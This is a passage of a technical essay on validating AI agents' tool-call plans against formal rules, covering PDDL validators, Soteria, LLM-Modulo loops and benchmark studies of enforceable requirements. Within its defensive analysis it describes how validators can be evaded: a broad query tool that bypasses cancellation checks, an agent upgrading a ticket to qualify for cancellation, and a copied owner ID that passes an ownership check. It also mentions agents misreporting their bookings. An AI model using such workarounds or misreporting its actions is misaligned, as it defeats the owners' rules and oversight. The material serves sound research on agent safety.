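# Checking AI agents' plans against written rules, and why this does not scale to open-ended tool use

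## What a plan validator checks and what it must be told

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. Some of the text the model produces is a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments on an outside system such as a booking database. A plan is a sequence or program of tool calls that the model proposes to complete a task. Some agents give the whole plan before acting, while others give it one call at a time. A plan validator is a program that applies explicit rules to accept or refuse these proposals.

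Engineers build validators because models do not reliably follow an organisation's rules when given them as written instructions. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 50 customer-service tasks, with an airline's rules supplied as ordinary text. The model broke at least one rule in nine of the tasks. Validators can prevent such errors where the possible actions are few and someone has described them in advance. They work much less well for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

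### Between the proposal and the execution

A language model cannot cancel a ticket by itself. Another program has to read its output and carry out the call. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call this surrounding software the harness and distinguish it from the model, which proposes actions, and the environment, which the actions change. A validator belongs in the harness and should run after the model proposes an action and before the harness executes it.

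Adding a validator where tool calls are executed can take very little code. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an experiment with an airline agent whose tool calls all passed through a single function. The researchers replaced that function with one that checks each data-changing call against a set of rules and the current contents of the database. When a call breaks a rule, the new function leaves the database unchanged and returns an ordinary error message to the model.

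The airline agent in that experiment is a standard test case. The original version comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a second language model plays the customer, and *τ²-Bench* (Barres and colleagues, 2025) is its successor. Apart from the means of talking to the customer, the agent has fourteen tools, which *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists by name. With them it can book, change and cancel reservations, search for flights, look up customers and flight statuses, issue travel certificates, do arithmetic and hand the customer over to a human colleague. The tool names and the types of argument each tool takes make up the agent's action vocabulary. This vocabulary is closed, meaning that it is fixed and fully described in advance. An open vocabulary can change, is not fully described in advance, or both.

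Suppose a customer asks this agent to cancel a ticket. Under the airline's written policy the agent must first obtain the customer's ID, the reservation number and the reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel on any one of four grounds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
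- the ticket is for business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason given.

The agent must also get an explicit yes before it updates the booking database. The booking software enforces none of the cancellation rules, and the policy includes a warning to the agent about this. Yao and colleagues made the software enforce some other rules, such as rejecting a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but left the agent to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

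### Three checks on one cancellation

The simplest check is whether each tool call has the right form. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used specification for connecting tools to language models, requires each tool to have a name and an input schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments it expects. A schema check rejects a cancellation that lacks a reservation number, or a call to a tool that does not exist, but it accepts a correctly formed request to cancel a stranger's ticket.

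Catching that requires a rule about content. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that runs before the cancellation tool and checks that the user making the request owns the ticket. The test is easy to program, but the validator needs access to the airline's records as well as the text of the call.

Other requirements concern the order of calls, such as a requirement to check whether the customer has flown before cancelling anything. He and colleagues write this one as a logical formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

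∀c ∈ Cancel. ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

The formula is true if, before every cancellation call, a tool that tests for unflown trips was called for the same reservation and returned "true". To evaluate the formula, a validator needs a log of past calls with their arguments and results.

Each rule tests one or more predicates, which are named yes-or-no conditions such as "this user owns this ticket" or "no part of this trip has been flown". A predicate that looks obvious in English can still take work to define. For example, the airline's policy lists four statuses for a flight on a given date (available, delayed, on time and flying). None of them is "flown", so whoever writes the rule must derive it from other data.

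The acceptability specification is the full set of rules and predicates that formally states which plans are acceptable. It would be complete if it decided every plan the agent could propose the way the agent's owners would want. Where it falls short, the validator makes either a false acceptance, letting through an action it should have refused, or a false refusal, blocking an action the task legitimately needed. Both errors can result from attaching a rule to the wrong tool or argument. *NOMOS* (2026) describes how this can happen in a system that compiles written policies into checks on single tool calls. If a prohibition checks an argument the call does not have, it never fires and the call goes through. An approval rule attached too broadly makes the agent ask the customer's permission even to look up a flight's status.

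A validator can avoid all false acceptances by refusing every plan. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) makes the more general point that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the original one too, but may also forbid behaviour that the original allowed. Any figure for violations prevented therefore needs to appear alongside a figure for tasks completed.

### Whole plans and single calls

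A validator can examine a complete plan before anything runs, or it can examine each call as the model makes it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state of the world just before it. Plans for real tasks usually need branches as well, because the right action depends on what the tools return. He and colleagues have the model write its plan as a small program, and they illustrate the method with a faulty cancellation plan:

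1. Look up the reservation.
2. Compute the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel; otherwise tell the customer that cancellation is not permitted.

Their verifier follows every path through this program and records which calls precede which. On the path where the agent refuses, there is no cancellation, so the formula about flown trips holds trivially. On the other path, the agent cancels without first testing for flown trips, so the formula fails. The verifier rejects the plan before any tool has run, so there is nothing to undo, and gives the model a diagnosis it can use to repair the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) describes a similar check that returns a counterexample, a specific run of the plan that breaks the rule.

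A per-call validator, or monitor, adds each proposed call to the log of calls already made and tests whether any rule now fails. It would also stop the faulty plan, but only at the cancellation, after two harmless lookups. The delay matters more when the earlier steps are costly. If the customer wants to swap one flight for another and the agent buys the new ticket first, no rule fails until the agent tries to cancel the old one, and by then the customer may hold two tickets. A check of the whole plan would reject it before the purchase. Even so, the repaired plan could satisfy the formula and still test for flown trips after buying the new ticket, unless someone had written another rule to prevent that.

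Some requirements cannot be enforced by any monitor. Schneider showed that a mechanism that observes an execution step by step, and can only halt it, can enforce a requirement only if three conditions hold. The requirement must apply to each execution separately, no later step may undo a violation, and every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. Requirements that meet these conditions are called safety properties because they rule out some definite bad event. One example is "Never cancel without first checking".

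One of the test sets from He and colleagues includes the rule "After writing a file, read it back." A monitor that sees only the execution so far has no grounds to refuse the write, because the agent could still either follow the rule or break it. A verifier with the whole plan can confirm that every path to successful completion includes the later read.

The whole-plan check runs before there are any results, so it relies on a contract for each tool, which states what the tool requires and what it guarantees in return. If a contract is wrong, the proof is unreliable. The model may also depart from the plan once it starts. For both reasons, He and colleagues kept a monitor running during execution, and their measurements suggest that it was needed. On the 50 airline tasks, agents working from an unchecked plan committed 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini 3 Flash. Plan verification,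 helped by a library of ready-made sub-plans, reduced these only to 12 and 22. Adding the monitor reduced both to zero.

The comparison did not include the monitor without the plan, so it does not show how much the plan contributed to completing tasks. Planning also adds to the cost, because the system draws up a new plan at each turn of these conversations. The average cost per airline task with GPT-5.4-mini rose from about 3 cents without any safeguard to 12.5 cents.

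### What a guarantee rests on

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), guarantees of this kind depend on two conditions. The policy must be in a formal language with precise semantics, so that each rule has one meaning and a program can check whether it holds. The policy also typically covers a well-defined set of actions, such as the calls that an operating system or a web service offers.

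The formula about flown trips meets the first condition, but "do not share sensitive data" does not meet it until someone defines "sensitive" as a predicate. The second condition is easier to overlook. If the airline gives its agent a fifteenth tool that runs any database query, the agent can delete a reservation without calling the cancellation tool. The formula constrains only calls to the cancellation tool, so a plan that uses the query tool instead satisfies it, and the validator accepts the plan. The specification no longer covers every way to delete a reservation, even though no rule has changed and the validator has no bug. The Model Context Protocol allows the list of available tools to change over time, so an engineer cannot assume a fixed vocabulary.

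Christodorescu and colleagues also insist that every way of performing an operation pass through the check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. A validator offers no assurance about calls that reach the outside system by another route.

A validator can establish that a plan conforms to its specification, but not that the specification expresses what its owners meant. One rule in the worked example from He and colleagues permits cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. This simplification is harmless in an illustration, but in the airline's actual policy, booking within the last 24 hours is only one of four alternative grounds for cancellation. A validator given only the simplified rule would produce a valid proof and still wrongly reject a cancellation for a business-class customer who booked last week.

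The same caution applies to their result of zero violations across 207 tasks and four models. They counted violations against their own formulas, so the figure shows agreement with those formulas. While auditing the results, they found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out, and they corrected the set. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a language model compiled the airline policy into 16 prohibitions, which gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. However, a deterministic validator will repeat its one mistake every time that case comes up.

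As an ideal standard of correctness, Christodorescu and colleagues propose that the written policy and the formal one should agree on whether to authorise an action in every state the system can reach. No program can check this directly, because the written policy is in ordinary language and can be read in more than one way.

### Agents with one job and agents for any job

How hard it is to write a good specification depends heavily on the kind of agent. Hong and colleagues distinguish domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need, from general-purpose agents, which have broad tools and take on whatever the user asks. The airline agent is domain-specific and cannot access the internet or run code of its own. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, is general-purpose and can edit files, execute commands and go online.

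Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, looking for requirements precise enough that one could prove whether an agent had met them. Five benchmarks, all for domain-specific agents, stated such requirements for the agent as a whole. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents did. Benchmarks reflect researchers' interests and may not match what companies write for their own products, so the count is only indirect evidence about practice. Most of the domain-specific benchmarks also lacked such requirements, so a narrow scope does not guarantee them.

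Preparing the rules for a narrow agent can take little work. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of their three test sets, mostly reading the policies and checking formulas that a language model had drafted, and ended with 24, 33 and 41 formulas. But for the airline, they started with a written policy and a short list of tools whose behaviour somebody had already documented. An organisation that wants the same assurance for another agent must work out what to write down, who knows enough to write it, and how much work it will take.

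## Checking plans when every action is known in advance

Researchers in automated planning, a field of AI much older than language models, have long used programs to check plans. These programs need a description of the planning task, which researchers usually write in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), introduced in 1998. The description has two parts, the domain and the problem. The domain lists the predicates and includes an action model for each action, giving its preconditions (what must hold before it) and its effects (what it changes). The problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

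VAL, a validator from 2004 that researchers still use, takes a domain, a problem and a plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) defines its output as "valid" if the plan achieves the goal from the initial state under the domain's action models, and an error report otherwise.

### A failing plan for three blocks

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a robot hand moves blocks around a table, one at a time. The hand has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, and unstack it again. In PDDL, the first of these reads:

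```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The variable ?x can be any block. A block is clear if nothing sits on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A proposed plan has six steps: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The validator starts with the initial facts. At each step, it checks the action's preconditions against the current facts. If they hold, it deletes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and moves to the next step.

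| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty: hold | A and B on table; A and B clear; hand holds C |
| 2 | put down C | hand holds C: holds | A, B and C on table; all clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up A | A clear, A on table, hand empty: hold | B and C on table; B and C clear; hand holds A |
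| 4 | stack A on B | hand holds A, B clear: hold | A on B; B and C on table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up B | B clear: **fails** | |

The validator rejects the plan at step 5 because A is now on top of B. If the plan had stopped after step 4, the hand could have carried out every action, but the validator would still have rejected the plan because B would not be on C at the end. Moving B before A fixes the plan.

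### Four action models, 34 million plans

With three blocks there are 18 possible moves: three ways to pick up a block, three to put one down, six to stack one on another and six to unstack one. That allows 18^6, or about 34 million, sequences of six moves, all covered by only four hand-written action models.

The number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of action models needed to check them. An agent with twenty actions has 20^10, or about 10^13, possible plans of ten steps. Nobody could go through them all and mark the good ones, but the validator needs only twenty action models. To check one plan, it performs at most ten precondition tests, ten updates and one goal test. A twenty-first action would add more than six trillion possible ten-step plans and require one more action model.

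This works because the current state contains everything about the past that affects which moves are possible next. Earlier moves affect whether the hand can pick up B only by changing the facts in that state, so the author never has to consider combinations of moves. Checking a plan is also far easier than finding one. Finding a plan in classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, whereas the time needed to check a plan grows only in proportion to its length.

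A grammar can also cover many plans with a few rules. *Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grammar for 15 tools that process images and text, with rules such as "a text-to-image tool applied to a text gives an image". The grammar describes an unlimited number of plans, and at each step the software offers the language model only the choices that keep the plan valid. But the rules cover only data types, so a plan could satisfy them by summarising the same text for ever. The researchers therefore added a separate limit of one use per tool.

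A plan can also pass VAL's check, because it is executable and reaches its goal, and still break an organisation's rules. Some of those rules can be written as preconditions. If "this user owns this reservation" is a precondition of the cancellation action, that one line applies to every plan containing a cancellation.

### What the action models take for granted

A validator of this kind is reliable only if three assumptions about the world hold. One is that each action model lists every effect. The model for picking up a block does not list any effect on the other blocks, so the validator assumes they stay where they are. Without that convention, each model would also have to list everything the action leaves unchanged, a difficulty McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969, now called the frame problem. But if the hand can knock over the neighbouring stack, the convention fails, and the validator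 may check the rest of the plan against facts that are no longer true.

The validator's result is also reliable only if the description of the initial state is complete and accurate, and nothing except the plan changes the world. In an airline's booking system, the customer's record may be out of date, or another customer may buy the last seat between the check and the purchase.

Action models are harder to write when the actions leave room for choice. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, describes a system in which a PDDL planner arranged a trip and gave each booking to an agent built on a language model. The planner decided that a flight must be booked, and the agent chose which one. An agent could complete its booking and still make the plan unworkable, for example by choosing a flight that conflicted with a later step. It could also misreport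 what it had booked. The researchers added a monitor that checks the state after each booking, corrects the PDDL facts and calls for a new plan where necessary. They did not try to list every flight an agent might choose, because the model could then be too large for the planner to use.

### A model that proposes and critics that refuse

A validator can reject a bad plan but does not have to supply a better one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed leaving that job to a language model, in an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo:

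1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics checks it. VAL can be one critic, and a program that adds up the cost of a trip can be another.
3. If a critic objects, a controller collects the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.
4. The loop ends when every critic that tests correctness accepts the plan, or when a fixed number of rounds has passed.

The critics must be sound, meaning that they accept only plans that are correct according to their own description of the task. Any plan that leaves the loop is then correct by that description. The loop is not guaranteed to produce a plan, because the language model may never propose a correct one.

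The proposal rested on a claim that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. In 2024 the evidence that they could not plan reliably looked strong. Without a worked example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems and GPT-4o solved 35.5%. The researchers then disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. On this "Mystery" version, no model solved more than one problem without an example.

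The loop helped a good deal on ordinary Blocksworld. In experiments from 2023 that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, a language model with VAL as its critic reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds. It reached 70% on Logistics, another standard planning problem, but only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. VAL was just as reliable there, but the model rarely proposed a plan VAL could accept.

Travel planning is closer to what people ask of agents. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used 180 requests, such as one for a three-day trip for one person on a budget of $1,400. The prompt already contained the available flights, hotels and restaurants, so the model needed no tool calls. One group of critics checked the plan's format, another checked common-sense requirements such as varied restaurants, and a third checked hard limits such as the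 budget. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) later repeated the test with newer models in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*. Both studies allowed up to ten rounds.

| Model | Acceptable plans, model alone | With critics, up to 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

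The critics in both studies came from the benchmark's own scoring rules, so the figures measure how often a model found an acceptable plan within ten rounds, not whether the critics were right. Even with the best model, three requests in four ended without an accepted plan.

The gains were larger on some simpler scheduling tasks. GPT-4o went from 3.4% to 40% on planning trips between cities, and from 56.1% to 83.3% on finding a time for a meeting. On the hardest trips, with ten cities, it went from solving none of the 200 problems to solving six.

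All these scores come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they don't show how well current models plan unaided. A better model will satisfy the critics more often, but the guarantee still won't cover any requirement that no critic tests.

### Verifying a plan before the results are known

VAL can follow a single state through a plan because a basic PDDL action always has the same effects in a given state. But an airline agent's plan branches on results that the tools have not yet returned. To handle this, *Soteria*, the system from He and colleagues that checked the faulty cancellation plan in the previous section, tracks a formula through the plan instead of the list of facts that VAL uses.

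The system represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a graph in which each node is a stage of the procedure and each edge contains at most one action, such as a tool call. A guard is a condition, such as "the customer booked at most 24 hours ago", that must be true for the agent to take an edge. Each node's formula describes all the combinations of data that could arise there. A tool call adds to the formula whatever the tool's contract guarantees about the result, and a guard adds its condition. Where two branches meet, the verifier joins their formulas with "or".

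Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tests three things:

- every tool call satisfies the precondition in the tool's contract;
- the agent can reach every stage and can always move on from it until the plan ends;
- every complete path satisfies the policy formulas.

The faulty cancellation plan passes the second test because its two guards, "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours", cover every possible result, but it fails the third test.

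For the policy test, the verifier tracks both the order of calls and provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from. One airline rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. If the model made up the amount in the plan, the verifier rejects the plan because the amount has no link to a lookup.

Writing a plan that passes all these checks is hard for a language model, and the library of ready-made sub-plans helped considerably. Each sub-plan covers one procedure, such as a cancellation, and has its own contract, so the larger plan can use it like a tool. Given eight retries, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with the library and in 38 of 60 without it.

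During execution, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. It may depart from the plan as long as the monitor finds no broken rule. A strict mode permits only the steps in the plan, so it would block even a harmless lookup of a second reservation that the customer had asked about. In either mode, the system stops if a tool returns a result that the tool's contract rules out.

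He and colleagues compared this system with four alternatives. One was a model that had the written policy but no safeguard. Another was NeMo Guardrails, which they set up so that a language model judged each call. The other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, are monitors that apply explicit rules but do not draw up a plan. The table shows some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the comparison. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed in brackets by the share completed without breaking a rule.

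| Test set | No safeguard | AgentSpec | *Soteria* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 64.0% (52.0%) | 62.0% (56.0%) | 88.0% (88.0%) |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 53.5% (46.5%) | 44.7% (37.7%) | 90.4% (90.4%) |
| Toolathlon, 43 tasks | 30.2% (11.6%) | 27.9% (9.3%) | 18.6% (18.6%) |

The researchers counted violations against their own formulas, so the plain completion rates are the fairer comparison. Those rates also rose sharply on the airline and retail tasks. Much of the retail gain came from the guidance the plan gave. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that required one.

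The results differed on Toolathlon, which is the closest of the three sets to open-ended tool use because its tasks involve files, terminals and documents. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without any safeguard and 8 with *Soteria*, although only 5 of the 13 completed without a safeguard satisfied all the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer tasks with *Soteria* than without it.

The advantage over a simpler monitor is uncertain for the smaller models too. The researchers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of the main experiment's eight. *Soteria* completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, AgentSpec let through an average of 4.4 violations per run, while *Soteria* let through none.

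These checks depend on the formulas and contracts that people supply, and one of the airline tests shows how a formula can miss a violation. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. An agent without safeguards upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark's scorer gave the agent full marks. He and colleagues regard the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, yet their formula requires only that an earlier lookup showed a business-class ticket. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again and checked for flown trips would satisfy both of their cancellation formulas.

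### Letting a language model write the formal description

People checked the formulas and contracts for *Soteria* and wrote the classical PDDL domains. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested having a language model do this work separately for each plan. They took plans in ordinary English from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, and simplified the task to deciding whether each plan was valid.

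GPT-5 translated each problem and plan into a finite model of states and transitions, with a variable for each fact and a counter that steps through the actions in order. It also wrote the goal as the temporal logic formula F(goal), which means "the goal holds at some point". NuSMV, a program that checks such models, then searched for a run that violates the formula.

This process was right in 95.89% of the cases where it gave a verdict. It gave no verdict in 6.87% of all cases because errors in the translation kept the software from parsing it, and the researchers left these cases out of the score. Counting them as failures would lower the score to about 89%. Most of the wrong verdicts rejected valid plans. The process accepted only 93.34% of the valid plans, but 99.44% of the plans it accepted were valid.

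The researchers also asked GPT-5 to judge the plans directly, without a formal model. It was right 99.59% of the time and took about a third as long. The older GPT-4o scored much lower, but it was also more accurate without the checker (80%) than with it (52%). The formal step made the verdicts worse on this test, most likely because of mistakes in translation. The researchers also noticed that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

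The score for direct judgement is evidence against the 2024 claim that language models cannot verify plans, at least for problems as short and well described as these. However, a direct judgement does not produce a proof for another program to check. The formal method does, but the proof is about the translated plan, so someone still has to establish that the translation is faithful.

The same difficulty affects systems that let language models repair the PDDL as they go. Mangannavar and colleagues' system drafts a domain and a problem from a request in ordinary language. A planning program then looks for a plan, and VAL checks it. If the check fails, a controlling model chooses one of 21 routines, which can correct the syntax, add missing initial facts or alter the plan. This repeats until VAL accepts the plan. The researchers' contribution was to train a small model to choose the routines.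 It matched or exceeded GPT-5-mini's success rate in the same role and cut the cost of choosing from 18 cents per task to 0.4 cents.

Here, "valid" means that the plan fits a domain description that the system wrote and may have changed. If the domain leaves out a precondition, VAL will accept plans that ignore it. A person who approves the domain once, before any plans arrive, reduces this risk and can reuse the domain for every later task.

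### When the action models are incomplete

Even a careful author may leave some preconditions and effects out of the action models. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, developed a method for judging plans in this case. They assume that everything in the models is true and that the initial state is fully known.

The method also relies on the author to state when an action does not depend on a particular fact, does not make it true, or does not make it false. The author can use a shorthand to say that an action's list of preconditions or effects is complete.

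A program then works backwards through the plan, keeping track of the facts that later steps or the goal still need. It records a risk whenever an action might destroy one of those facts and the author has not ruled this out. It records another whenever an action might have a precondition that nobody listed. Two further types of risk apply to plans that should fail according to the action models but might work if the models are incomplete. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan times the number of facts.

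One of their examples can be restated in airline terms. Suppose the agent must change a flight, which requires the reservation to be open, and issue a compensation certificate, which has no listed preconditions. Either order satisfies the listed preconditions. Changing the flight first carries three risks, because each of the two actions might have a hidden precondition and issuing the certificate might undo the change. Issuing the certificate first carries four. The same two hidden preconditions are possible, changing the flight might cancel the certificate, and issuing the certificate might close the reservation before the agent can change the flight. The method ranks the first order higher because it has fewer risks. Adding a statement that certificates never close reservations would make the two orders equal.

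Garland and Lesh proved that a plan with no risks will succeed whatever is missing from the action models. They also identified critical risks, which arise where the plan has only one source for a fact it needs. A plan with a critical risk would fail under at least one way of completing the action models that is consistent with all the author's statements.

Most plans have many risks, so in practice the method ranks plans by number of risks rather than accepting or rejecting each one. The researchers tested the ranking on artificial planning problems with some preconditions and effects hidden. In one experiment, the plans differed only in the order of seven actions. Of all these plans, 76.7% succeeded, compared with 87.6% of the plans in the tenth with the fewest risks. In the other experiment, the plans used different actions to reach the same goal, and the figures were 74.7% and 85.4%.

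The researchers first tried the method on existing planning domains, but small omissions in those domains made almost every plan fail. They then generated problems in which 65% to 85% of plans would still work. The gains therefore apply to action models that are already nearly right. Even among the least risky plans, about one in eight failed in the first experiment, which is a high rate for actions that nobody can undo.

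The method also checks only facts that the plan or the goal needs. If issuing a certificate had the unlisted effect of closing the customer's account, and no later step used the account, the program would record no risk. The author could add "the account is still open" to the goal, but every action in the plan would then count as a possible threat to the account until someone stated otherwise. Protecting that one fact across a set of twenty actions could take twenty statements.

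## Deciding which requirements a program can check

Rules for an agent usually begin as sentences in a policy document, and a program can enforce only some of them. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for benchmarks that state precise requirements, worked out which of those requirements a program could enforce, and measured how agents behaved with and without the enforcement. An engineer can sort a policy's requirements in much the same way.

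### Requirements precise enough to check

Hong and colleagues call a requirement verifiable if one could prove whether an agent had met it, though they set no exact threshold. Their literature search returned 413 papers. A language model, whose labels had closely matched a human's on a sample of 100, removed those that proposed no benchmark. The researchers reviewed the remaining 301 by hand and kept 80 benchmarks.

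| What the benchmark tells the agent | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 38 | 11 |
| Only goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for the agent as a whole | 0 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for one task only | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear from the paper | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 25 |

61% of the benchmarks state no requirements, and another 24% state only goals. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent fails if it helps to forge a passport, but the instructions don't state that safety comes before obedience. A typical goal is "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no definition of "unsafe".

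Unstated requirements are a problem because people disagree about them. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent to ask permission every time it shares private information. Another benchmark, MPCI, requires it to share such information without asking when the social setting makes that appropriate. Even one benchmark can be inconsistent. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the rules behind CRMArena-Pro, a test for agents that handle customer records, from its test cases. In one case the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but in another it should answer almost the same question, and no single rule fits both.

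Two benchmarks give verifiable rules for individual tasks, such as asking permission before clicking a "Create group" button. Hong and colleagues left these rules out of the rest of the study, partly because a person or a model would have to write new ones for every request.

A verifiable rule can still have more than one reading, and someone has to choose one before a program can check the rule. One rule classed as verifiable, from the airline policy, says "If any portion of the flight has already been flown, the agent cannot help." Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the same policy and pointed out that "the flight" could mean the whole reservation or only the part the customer wants to change. In one run, the model Mistral-Large-3 refused to help with the remaining flights of a partly used reservation, but in another run of the same task it offered to cancel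 the return trip. Cao found 15 such gaps in the airline policy, affecting seven of the 50 test tasks.

### Six kinds of check

For the second part of the study, Hong and colleagues needed policies with verifiable rules for the whole agent. Five benchmarks had such policies, and four of those were about customer service. They chose the most widely used of the four, the airline test in *τ²-Bench*, and the only benchmark from another field, CAR-bench. CAR-bench tests a car's voice assistant, which has 58 tools according to *Policy as Code* (2026). To cover a third field, they had language models write an 88-rule policy for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant that reads and updates medical records.

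They then asked whether any of six kinds of check could enforce each requirement. Their examples all concern an airline agent.

| Check | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Tests a call's arguments, often against stored records, before the tool runs | Before a cancellation, compare the user's ID with that of the ticket's owner |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output of the wrong form | Reject anything that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user |
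| Temporal logic | Enforces an order among calls | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Controls where data can go | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Asks the user directly, without relying on the model to ask | Require a confirmation before a cancellation |
| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

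When a policy requires the user's explicit confirmation, a program can check for it if the software shows the user the details and a confirmation button, because the click leaves a record. If the model instead asks the question and interprets the reply, the validator has to rely on the model's interpretation.

The results varied between the three policies. Many sentences in the airline policy only gave information, such as what a customer's profile contains, so the researchers counted them as out of scope.

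| Policy | Sentences or rules examined | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by a program | Enforceable by API validation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 | 16 |

Overall, a program could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 (95%) needed only API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation or response templates. The other five, all from the medical policy, needed temporal logic or control of information flow, which take more work to build.

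None of the airline rules needed temporal logic, although He and colleagues wrote the rule about flown trips as a formula about the order of calls. The difference comes from where the check runs. A validator that has access only to the log must confirm that the agent looked up the flights before cancelling. A check inside the cancellation tool can look them up itself, so the agent's earlier actions do not matter. *Policy as Code* also puts its agent's fixed rules in the code of the tools, and the model needs no extra reasoning steps to comply with them.

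Even a simple check depends on where its inputs come from. To test who owns a ticket, Hong and colleagues required the agent to supply the user's ID as an argument when it cancels. The check passes if this ID matches the one on the reservation, even if the ID did not come from the customer. An agent could look up a stranger's reservation, copy the owner's ID from it and pass. An airline could prevent this by taking the ID from the customer's login.

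The 74% figure describes requirements that somebody had already written down in a checkable form, so it is weak evidence about the other benchmarks, most of which state no requirements. The medical policy may also be easier to check than usual, because the researchers asked the model for verifiable rules, although they did not mention enforcement. They classified the requirements themselves, discussed the borderline cases and published their labels. They regard 74% as a conservative lower bound, since someone else might find ways to check more of the requirements. But the count gives every requirement equal weight, and the 33 they could not find a way to check could include some of the most important.

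### Four kinds of requirement that resist

Hong and colleagues grouped the requirements that no check could enforce into four kinds.

Under the style requirements, the medical assistant must stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement. A program can search a reply for forbidden words, but a reply can be biased without containing any of them.

Under the **no-fabrication** requirement, the airline agent may give only information that came from the user or the tools. A program can compare a number in a tool call with earlier results, as the provenance rules in *Soteria* do for refunds. Tracing every claim in a paragraph of ordinary English is much harder. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a validator with a mathematically proved decision procedure, notes that no check on tool calls can stop harm caused by the text of a reply.

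One procedure-following rule is that an agent booking a flight should collect the customer's details before the details of the trip. A program can enforce the order of two tool calls, but the agent may collect this information in conversation rather than through tool calls. Hong and colleagues suggest giving each stage of the booking to a separate agent. The software could then withhold the trip stage until the customer stage is complete, but someone would have to redesign the agent to enforce one rule.

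Some rules look precise but depend on a common-sense judgement about meaning. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks" for it, and someone has to decide which messages count as asking.

### Rewriting the rule on compensation

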